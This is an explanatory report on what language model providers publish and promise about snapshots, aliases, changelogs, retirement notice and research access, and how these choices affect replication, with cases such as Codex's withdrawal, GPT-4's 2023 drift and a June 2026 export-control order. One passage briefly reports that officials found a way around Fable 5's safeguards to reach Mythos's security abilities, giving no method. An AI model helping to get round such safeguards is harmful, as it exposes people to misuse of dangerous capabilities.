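# What Language Model Providers Can Publish to Support Independent Research: Versions, Training Data and Access

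## What research on a commercial language model requires

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow a given text. It can repeat this step to write answers, translate, label documents or produce computer code. A model's provider is the company or institute that trains it and offers it to others. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the best-known models and sell access to them. Academics in many fields now experiment on these models or use them as tools in other experiments, often as ordinary customers. The provider decides which version of the model they can use, how long it stays available and how much they can find out about it. Those decisions affect whether other researchers can repeat the work, and sometimes whether its conclusions were justified.

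### From request to answer

Researchers usually access a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the provider's servers. Each request contains some text, the name of a model and a few settings.

The provider's software first matches the name to a model. Some names stand for a snapshot, a fixed version that never changes under that name. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer snapshot at any time. The software may then place a system prompt, a set of instructions written by the provider, in front of the user's text, and may run filters that look for forbidden requests. A router passes everything on to one of many servers, and only there does the language model proper do its work. It consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.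 The calculation gives a score z to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the model's vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. More filters may check the answer before the user sees it.

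The provider can change any part of this chain without the user seeing the change. Aliases are the clearest example. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes chat-latest as a name that points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has four entries recording its release or updates between May and August 2026. Providers make firmer promises about snapshots. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

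Users cannot tell from a name alone whether it is an alias or a snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists one snapshot for that model, whose name has no date.

Changes that leave a model's name the same can matter too. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that reads images, and announced that some image tasks might improve. Faults are harder to track, because the provider may not know about them either. InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, which are served on three hardware platforms, in August and early September 2025. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude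 Sonnet 4.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure from outside how often such changes happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes many users' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and it could miss a change that does not affect the first token. The researchers also asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not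 reply and two would not share details.

### The model as object and as instrument

Researchers need different things from a provider depending on whether they are studying a model or using it as an instrument. A linguist might study whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, and a computer scientist might measure how well it writes code. A political scientist might instead use a model to label thousands of speeches as hostile or friendly, then use the labels in a statistical analysis of how parties behave. That study is about parties, but its findings are weaker if the model changes partway through the labeling or becomes unavailable before anyone can check the labels.

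Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, distinguish three standards for such a study. It is replicable if the same data, code and model give the same results. It is reproducible if the same model gives similar findings on new data, though some disciplines swap the meanings of these two terms. It is robust if the same data give similar findings under other reasonable choices of model, version or prompt. Using three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show that the choice of measurement method can reverse the sign of a coefficient in the later analysis. Even a few changed labels can distort the results if they belong to influential observations.

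Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend running the same task many times, reporting the centre and spread of the results, and counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution, even if the individual outputs differ. They also point out that human coders disagree with each other, and with themselves a year later, so critics sometimes hold language models to a standard that older methods never met. This is a fair point, and it reduces what researchers who use a model as an instrument need from its provider. But a later researcher can recover the distribution only if the model still exists and hasn't changed. A model can also repeat the same mistake on every run, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera still advise correcting the labels against a sample coded by experts.

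### Three obstacles to inference

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic account of what can go wrong. It starts by distinguishing closed models from open-weight models. People can use a closed model only through the provider's service, which takes in text, runs a hidden procedure and returns text. Anyone can download the complete weights of an open-weight model, along with enough code and description of the architecture to run it. Fully open models also come with their training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

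The first obstacle is the versioning problem. Results from an experiment on a model apply to later use only if the model's name still refers to the same system. With closed models, it may not, because the provider can update the system, retire the old version, or change details such as hardware and numerical precision without outsiders learning of it. Michaelov and colleagues cite measured differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers can no longer use either of those GPT-3.5 versions. The paper argues that a provider could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving assurances that others could trust. To the authors' knowledge, no provider does all three. Anthropic now partly closes this gap with pinned model IDs, which meet the first condition for the weights. However,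 each ID has its own retirement date, Anthropic's promise does not cover the serving infrastructure, and outsiders have to take it on trust.

A second obstacle, which they call the credit assignment problem, is that researchers can't tell which part of a product produced an answer. A commercial product may combine a language model with a system prompt, filters, web search, a memory of earlier conversations and hidden reasoning steps. If it does well at arithmetic, the cause may be a calculator. Anthropic ran into this problem in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, its programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. The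 line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time on a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The weights had not changed, and customers who used the API directly were unaffected. Anyone who tested Opus 4.7 through Claude Code between 16 and 20 April could not separate the model's performance from the effect of that instruction.

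Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outside researchers to solve this problem. A provider could solve it by hosting the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting users fully customise the system around it.

The last problem is information restriction. Even a stable and well-described system may not give researchers the quantities they need. A doctor using a model that suggests a diagnosis would want to know how confident the prediction is, and most methods of estimating this use the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is a poor substitute, because nothing guarantees that the stated number matches the computed one. Finer tests of what a model has learned also need these probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater instead.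 Researchers want to compare the probability of "leaves", which is unusual but possible, with that of "water", which is impossible, and they cannot do this if they see only the model's top answer.

Some APIs return probabilities for the most likely tokens. In the 2025 monitoring study, 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them for between 5 and 20 tokens. These probabilities help with confidence estimates, but a researcher who wants the probability of "water" gets it only if the word is among those tokens.

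### Which conclusions each kind of model can support

Michaelov and colleagues consider how the three problems affect six kinds of research goal. Their conclusion for each is below, with an example question.

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes | Can at least one system translate this text to a given standard? |
| Candidate solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes | Can a model propose a mathematical proof for others to check? |
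| Model evaluation | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes | How often does this model recognise prime numbers? |
| Model comparison | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes | Does one language model recognise them better than another? |
| Interpretability from behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes | Does performance improve in a regular way as models grow? |
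| Interpretability from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes | Which parts of the network carry out a given task? |

A stable version, as listed in the third row, is enough to evaluate a product as a whole, but evaluating the language model inside it also requires solving the credit assignment problem, as Michaelov and colleagues explain. For the last row, even open weights may not be enough. A researcher who asks how a mechanism arose may also need the training data and checkpoints, which are available only for fully open models such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. Training data also matter for ordinary evaluation because they may include the test questions.

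Once downloaded, an open-weight model does not change, and a researcher can run it without the surrounding product and examine every probability and internal state. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever they can, and reviewers to treat the unjustified use of a closed model as possible grounds for rejection. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) likewise urge psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise what they report.

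Michaelov and colleagues answer two obvious objections. The first is that closed models perform better. They reply that such claims rest on comparisons that closed models make unreliable, so reported performance alone is no reason to choose one. This seems too strict when the performance gap is large, or when the question is what the most capable systems can do, although an existence proof would often be enough for that purpose. The second objection is the cost of running a large model, which takes equipment and skill. They point to companies that host open-weight models cheaply, and state that these services resolve the versioning problem.

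The measurements contradict this last claim. Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study, 34 affected open-weight models hosted by companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of several such hosts, also concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using, because hosts differ in numerical precision, safety filters and the length of text they accept. A stable model file is therefore useful only to people who know that the host is running it and how the host has set it up.

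Running the file oneself removes the doubt about the host, but the choice of software can still affect the results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held the weights, settings and hardware constant and changed only the program that runs the model. On a test of school mathematics, one small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular alternative. This was the largest gap in their main experiment, where many others were below one point. On a different type of graphics processor, the gaps reached 17.2 points. The ranking of models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of software and test. The "yes" for open weights therefore holds, provided that researchers report the software along with the model, which they cannot do for a closed model.

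### When only the commercial product will do

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models in three situations, including existence proofs and solutions that people can check. An existence proof needs only one success, and other researchers can use it as an upper baseline for more open systems, even if that baseline is unstable. A checkable solution can be judged without relying on the model, so a mathematical proof remains valid after the provider has retired the model that found it. Neither use shows how the model will behave next time.

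The remaining case is research on the products people use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to commercial chatbots, and a study of how these chatbots affect their users, or of the biased and misleading answers they give, has to examine the chatbots themselves. Researchers cannot substitute an open-weight model on a university server, much as they cannot study a medicine on sale by testing a similar compound.

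In these studies, credit assignment is much less of a problem because the system prompt and filters are part of what is being studied, but versioning is still just as serious a problem. If participants talk to a chatbot in March and its provider changes the system prompt in April, readers need to know which product the results describe, and only the provider can tell them. Similarly, if one team reports harmful behaviour and a second team fails to find it, the first may have been wrong, or the provider may have fixed the fault in the meantime. Outsiders cannot tell which without a dated record of changes. Researchers who use open models for all their other work still depend on the provider for this information, as does anyone who wants to act on the findings, such as a regulator or a school.

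The table below lists what a provider could do about each problem. It combines the proposals from Michaelov and colleagues with measures that follow from the incidents above.

| Problem | What a provider could publish | What a provider could promise |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | A dated changelog that covers system prompts, filters and serving software as well as weights; retirement dates | Exact snapshots that stay fixed and remain available for a stated period |
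| Credit assignment | The system prompt, and a list of the filters, tools and other components around the model | Access to the bare language model, or the option to switch the other components off |
| Information restriction | The method used to choose tokens; documentation of the training data | Token probabilities, including those for text that the researcher chooses; for work on internal mechanisms, the weights or access to internal states |

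## The withdrawal of Codex in 2023 and the notice given for retired models since

Other researchers cannot use a snapshot, even one that never changes, once its provider stops answering requests to it. OpenAI's Codex was a model that turned descriptions in ordinary language into computer programs. OpenAI had developed it from its GPT-3 language model, trained it mainly on public code from GitHub, and offered it since 2021 as a free trial version. On Monday 20 March 2023, the company announced that it would switch Codex off on Thursday 23 March, giving many academics only three days' warning.

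### Three days' notice for Codex

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded the same week in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. To estimate how much research depended on the model, they searched the preprint server arXiv for computer science papers written after August 2021 with "Codex" in their abstracts, and found 96. They considered this an undercount because the search missed papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft. But an abstract can mention Codex without the results depending on it. About a hundred papers is a reasonable estimate, although they also refer to "hundreds".

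They argue that if a newer model gives a different result, nobody without the original model can find out whether the first paper was wrong or the two models differ. OpenAI told users to move to GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) suggested that GPT-3.5 was probably better at programming, while Kapoor and Narayanan considered it worse in some settings. This disagreement hardly matters for replication, because researchers cannot use a different model, even a better one, to check whether the old result was sound.

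The loss also affected research unrelated to programming. jkronand (2023), a Twitter user writing a tutorial on prompting language models, complained that the past year's papers on the subject had all used one version of Codex, code-davinci-002. Some of those who replied argued that academics who build on a company's closed model should expect to lose it.

OpenAI's spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick pointed out that Codex, unlike the company's widely available models, had always been a free, limited trial with tight usage limits. This is a fair defence against complaints from paying customers, since OpenAI had sold nothing and promised nothing, but it does not help researchers, who could not download the model and run it themselves. After the criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would keep supporting Codex for researchers, who had to apply through a form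 and be approved by OpenAI. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that applicants did not know who counted as a researcher or how long they would have to wait, and that OpenAI offered access only "for a limited period of time".

OpenAI did not specify the period, but later records suggest how long it lasted. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June 2023, so the company was still running the model ten weeks after the announced shutdown. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's history of its retired models and services, lists code-davinci-002 a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Researchers' access probably ended then, a little over nine months after the first shutdown date. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models on its cloud service, let customers who had already set up code-davinci-002 keep using it until 5 July 2024, according to its *Azure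 OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

The model therefore stayed in service somewhere for more than a year after OpenAI gave three days' notice. Announcing that schedule in March 2023 would have required no extra computing and would have given researchers time to finish their experiments and check their results.

### The notice that providers now promise

OpenAI soon gave longer notice. In July 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that it would retire a group of older models in six months. It now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for programming or for use in ChatGPT. It may retire models with "preview" in their names with as little as two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. In some cases a customer can keep using a model after its shutdown date by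 paying for dedicated capacity, meaning servers reserved for that customer. OpenAI publishes no price for this and refers customers to its sales team.

Anthropic promises less notice, at least 60 days for publicly released models, but its *Model deprecations* also lists, for every active model, a date before which the company does not expect to retire it. That date is about a year after the model's release. The entry for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, reads "Not sooner than November 9, 2027".

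Microsoft goes further by scheduling retirement at launch, normally for 18 months after a model becomes generally available on its cloud service. It grants no extensions. Some outside companies whose models it hosts set shorter periods.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date known at launch | None | Earliest possible retirement, about 12 months ahead | Retirement, normally 18 months ahead |
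| Minimum notice | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before |
| Stated exceptions | Safety or compliance | None | Emergency retirement over compliance or security |
| Use after retirement | Paid dedicated capacity in some cases | By request, for one model | None |

Which rule is best for a researcher depends on the age of the model when the study begins. Let *a* be that age in months, and take a generally available model whose retirement the provider has not yet announced. The shortest time for which the researcher can count on it is then:

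OpenAI: 6  Anthropic: max(12 − a, 2)  Microsoft: 18 − a

On the day of release, this gives 6 months for OpenAI, 12 for Anthropic and 18 for Microsoft. For a model that is ten months old, it gives 6, 2 and 8. Anthropic's rule is therefore more useful than OpenAI's to a team that starts within six months of a release, and less useful after that. However, Microsoft closes a model to new customers a year after launch. The original authors can go on using it for another six months, but a team that has never used it cannot start.

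Notice may also miss some of the people who need it. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a model, so a team that finished its experiments months ago and is waiting for reviews may not be told. OpenAI has partly solved this by publishing the date in a form that software can read. OpenAI's *List models* defines a field called shutdown_date, which contains a model's shutdown date once announced and is otherwise empty. A team could check it daily with a few lines of code, and other companies could easily add the same field.

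### How far practice has followed the rules

Anthropic used to promise more. In an earlier edition of its retirement page, *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months' notice and gave each newer model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. The page lists the first Claude models as deprecated on 4 September 2024 and due for retirement on 6 November, so it describes the rules of autumn 2024. Anthropic had already made an exception for those models, giving 60 days' notice because few customers used them. The current table has a shorter period, and its "not sooner than" dates are labelled tentative rather than guaranteed.

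Anthropic shortened its notice periods during 2025. In January it gave six months' notice for Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3, and in June it gave slightly more than six months for Claude Opus 3. In August it gave 76 days for two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Since December 2025 every notice with a retirement date has been between 60 and 62 days. The older Sonnet 3.5 was on the autumn 2024 list of active models, so a researcher who chose it then, counting on six months' notice, got less than half of that. Anthropic did keep the model available for four months past the date it had guaranteed. A guaranteed date for a particular model seems to have been a safer basis for planning than a general notice period, which the provider can shorten after the researcher has chosen a model.

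OpenAI has usually kept to its six months' notice. On 22 April 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4 and several other old models on 23 October, and on 11 June that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. But on 14 October it gave only three months' notice, announcing that five snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions would shut down on 14 January 2027.

These models do not look like previews or specialised variants, which OpenAI illustrates with chat, programming and research versions. The six-month rule was already on OpenAI's website in August. The company gave the full six months' notice for the oldest GPT-4o snapshot in April and for GPT-5.1 on 1 October 2026, two weeks before the short notice. It may have had a safety or compliance reason, which its rules would allow, but it gives none in its list of shutdowns. It also left the decision out of its changelog,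 where it had announced the retirement of its speech-recognition models in August. By the end of October a developer had complained publicly that OpenAI had not given the required notice, and on the published evidence the complaint is justified.

The April notice followed the rule but contained mistakes, which developers collected in the replies to *Deprecation notice* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's email on the company's forum. OpenAI had named a model it was not retiring, which it corrected. It had also listed gpt-4-turbo, an alias, without saying what would happen to the snapshot behind it, and given an October shutdown date for a GPT-4 preview it had already switched off in March.

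A speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, disappeared from the list and came back. According to OpenAI's August 2026 history, the company shut the model down on 23 July, but according to its current list, the model runs until 6 January 2027. Researchers cannot rely on such a record to tell whether a replication was possible on a particular day. OpenAI could fix this by publishing each model's actual shutdown date next to the planned one.

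None of these promises covers the chat products that most people use. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT with no notice period (Willison, 2025). After users protested, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. Anyone studying how people talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT had a gap in their data that the API rules could not have prevented.

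### The life of a model and the life of a paper

Three snapshots from the second half of 2025 show how long a researcher can now expect a model to stay available. The release dates below come from OpenAI's changelog and the dates in Anthropic's model names. The last column follows a hypothetical study that starts three months after the model's release. Experiments and writing take five months, reviews take six, revisions take two, and the paper is published two months later. This timeline is only an illustration, since journals vary a great deal in how long they take.

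| Snapshot | Released | Retirement announced | Shutdown | Lifetime | The study at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | Reviews are still two months away |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | Reviews arrived the day before |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | Revision is just complete |

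With Opus 4.1, the authors cannot run any extra experiments that the reviewers ask for. With Sonnet 4.5, they have one day to run them. With GPT-5, they can answer the reviewers, but the model becomes unavailable two months before publication. Readers of the published paper cannot repeat the experiment in any of the three cases. If a computer science conference returned its reviews in three months, the authors would have a month left with Opus 4.1, but most readers still could not repeat the experiment.

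Models used to stay available longer. OpenAI introduced the GPT-4 snapshot gpt-4-0613 in June 2023 and scheduled its shutdown for October 2026, 40 months later. On the same hypothetical timetable, readers would have had almost two years to check a published result.

Longer notice would help a paper's authors more than its readers, because someone who first sees the paper after the shutdown gains nothing from the notice. In sixty days, authors who still have the money and staff can repeat the main experiment many times, save every output and run the checks that reviewers are likely to want. They can also run the same questions on the replacement model and record the difference for later researchers.

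Readers need snapshots to have a longer minimum life. A provider that wanted others to be able to check published work for one year would have to keep a snapshot for about 30 months on this timetable. It could announce the date at launch, as Microsoft does with its 18 months. The announcement would take little effort, but it would commit the provider to reserving servers for a model that customers might no longer use. It could also conflict with commercial secrecy, because competitors may be able to guess from a fixed retirement date when the next model is due.

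Another company sometimes keeps the same weights available for longer. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, as does Google for the version of Claude that it manages itself. Microsoft plans to let customers who already have customised versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot use them until October 2027, almost nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. These versions are poor substitutes for the original model because customisation changes the weights. OpenAI shuts down customised models together with the model they are based on, and it is ending the service that let customers make new ones.

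### What it costs to keep an old model running

Anthropic explains its retirements by cost. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company states that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available "scales roughly linearly" with their number. The reason is easiest to see with a simple formula. If a provider offers *n* models and answers *Q* requests in total, its costs are roughly

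C = nF + vQ

Here *v* is the cost of answering one request and *F* is the cost of keeping one model ready, whether or not anyone uses it. To answer requests immediately, a provider has to keep the model's weights in the memory of expensive processors, which then cannot serve a newer model. Engineers also have to maintain the surrounding software and watch for misuse. If old and new models cost about the same to keep ready, each additional model adds about *F* to the total cost.

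By early December 2026, Anthropic's tables listed 18 model names that customers could still use and 20 that it had retired. Offering all the retired models as well would roughly double the part of the cost that depends on *n*. This estimate is crude, because some names share an underlying model and older models may be cheaper to run than newer ones. The added cost is a good argument against keeping every model on full service, but a weaker one against keeping one or two that many published studies used.

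OpenAI has given different reasons for retiring models. In July 2023 it said it needed to make better use of its computing capacity. In April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. Several developers found this unconvincing, since they had already chosen and did not want to switch. OpenAI has also cited low demand. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Daily use is also a bad measure of a model's value to science, because researchers may need the model for only an afternoon to replicate a study.

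Researchers can usually wait for results, which could make *F* much smaller. A provider might load a retired model for one week each quarter and run the accumulated requests, using the processors for about one thirteenth of the time. Engineers would still have to maintain the old software, so only part of *F* would shrink. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity suggests that running a retired model is feasible when someone pays for it. Neither company has published the cost of keeping a single model available, and a figure would reveal something about its margins to competitors. Without one, outsiders cannot judge whether the cost is too high for research access.

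### Preserved weights and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them. It has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses extensively inside the company from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's retirement rules contain no such promise. Anthropic will also keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. It calls this a small, low-cost first step, since storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping them loaded on processors.

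Preserved weights do not help a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment today, because requests to a retired model fail just as they would if Anthropic had deleted it. Keeping the weights does allow Anthropic to reopen a model later, which it says it hopes to do at some point. It also allows the company to rerun the original test and publish the outputs if a disputed finding were important enough, although readers would have to trust a provider with an interest in the result. A court or a regulator could also order such a test.

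Weights alone may also not be enough to recover the old behaviour. Anthropic's promise does not mention the serving software, the safety filters or the method of choosing tokens. Pape and colleagues found that the serving software alone can change a model's test scores. To make preserved models useful for replication, a provider would have to archive that software and its settings along with the weights. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the weights file on the day of release, so that outsiders could confirm years later that the file was unchanged without seeing its contents. Since Anthropic's promise ends if the company does, a copy held by a library or another independent body would last longer. That copy would need strong security, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

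Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users can still use the model on Anthropic's chat website, and others can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. API access is more useful for replication because it gives researchers more control over the request.

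Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Opus 3 is the closest thing so far to a lasting version of what OpenAI improvised for Codex, and it shows that a provider can retire a model commercially and still give researchers access. It also has some of the same weaknesses, since the provider decides who gets access and Anthropic has not guaranteed it until any particular date. The company chose Opus 3 largely for its character, which many users and researchers found unusually compelling, and not for the number of published studies that had used it. It has not committed to doing the same for other models, so researchers who used Claude Haiku 3 or Sonnet 3.5 have no comparable way to get access. A provider that can keep only a few old models available could instead base its choice on the number of papers that used each one, which Kapoor and Narayanan counted for Codex in a single search.

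### The export-control order of June 2026

A provider can also lose the right to offer a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for all customers, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

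The order relied on export controls, laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explained that Fable 5 is built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing Mythos's computer security abilities. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the method was narrow and had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

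The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to three conditions: looking for and addressing security risks, cooperating with the government on rules for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to impose the restrictions again.

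No notice policy could have prevented this interruption. Anthropic's current table lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5, but such a date binds only the company that sets it, and only as far as the law allows. OpenAI and Microsoft include exceptions for such cases in their rules, while Anthropic's page has none. Stating the exception is more honest, though it would not have given anyone more notice.

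The effect on a study would have depended on its design. A team comparing several models on a fixed set of questions could have waited until July, but a team following the same people week by week as they used Fable 5 would have had a gap of almost three weeks in its data. The second team would also have needed to know whether the service was the same when it came back. Anthropic had just promised to address security risks, so its filters may have changed even if the weights had not. Even when a provider has no control over the order, it can publish the exact times at which access stopped and resumed, with a list of everything it changed in between. Security may justify leaving out the details of a filter, but it rarely justifies concealing that the filter changed.

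The order poses a further problem for science because it was aimed at foreign nationals. Americans lost access only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. If a provider could check its users' nationality, a similar order might let one member of a research group run an experiment but prevent a colleague from repeating it. Replication abroad would be impossible. That month, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, and the model did not reach the public API until 9 July.

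Researchers can protect themselves in part by saving all outputs as they go and running the main tests on a second model as well. The safest second model is a downloaded open-weight one, since neither its developer nor a government can switch off a copy on a university's own computers. A second model can keep a study from stopping altogether if the study uses a model as an instrument, but not if it is a study of Fable 5 itself.

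## GPT-4's changes between March and June 2023, and the case for dated versions and changelogs

A provider can change how a model behaves without changing its name. In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release that March, and OpenAI denied having degraded it. In July, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported measurements that seemed to confirm the users' suspicion. OpenAI has since retired the models, but the dispute over the measurements shows what dated versions make possible.

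### What Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured

OpenAI offered two dated snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues put the same questions to all four. Their first draft covered four tasks, which they later revised and extended. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024. The table gives the main results for GPT-4 from the revised text.

| Task | Measure | March | June |
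|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | Correct answers | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a short interval | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21% | 5% |
| 1,506 questions from opinion polls | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| 50 easy programming problems | Code that passed the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Questions that need several facts from Wikipedia | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
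| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| 467 visual puzzles | Correct answers | About 25% | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. It became much better at identifying prime numbers, answered slightly more of the sensitive questions (8%, up from 2%) and did worse on the Wikipedia questions.

Average scores also understated the change. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, so the June version had corrected some mistakes and made new ones. GPT-3.5 answered almost every poll question in both months, yet 27% of its opinions changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% (March) and 7.0% (June) of the answers differed, so random variation cannot explain most of the shift. A political scientist using GPT-3.5 to simulate survey respondents would have collected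 different data in June than in March.

Several of the largest changes were in format. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks before and after its computer code, and the website that checked the code rejected the whole answer. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March (26 problems) to 70% in June (35 problems). The same answers therefore show a sharp drop or an improvement, depending on whether the researcher removes the marks first. The gain on the Wikipedia questions is doubtful for the same reason. The test program required answers in a fixed format, and in one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but received an error because it had not used that format.

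### A test that contained only prime numbers

In the first draft's most striking result, GPT-4's score on 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 prime?" fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the withdrawal of Codex that spring, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that such a test cannot show whether a model has lost an ability or changed its behaviour.

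Their objection is easy to state in symbols. Let *p* be the share of primes that a model calls prime, *q* the share of composites that it calls prime, and *s* the share of primes in the test. Then

accuracy = s·p + (1 − s)·(1 − q)

If every number in the test is prime, *s* is 1 and the accuracy is *p*. A program that always prints "prime" then scores 100% and one that always prints "composite" scores 0%, although neither does any arithmetic. Researchers need the difference *p* − *q* to tell whether a model can separate primes from composites, and they can't measure *q* without testing composites.

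Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same four snapshots 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. In most of the answers they read, the models listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. They concluded that all four were equally bad at the task and that OpenAI had changed only which answer each model guessed. They also thought a change in behaviour was generally more plausible than a change in ability, because a model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and providers do not repeat, while companies regularly adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is much cheaper further training.

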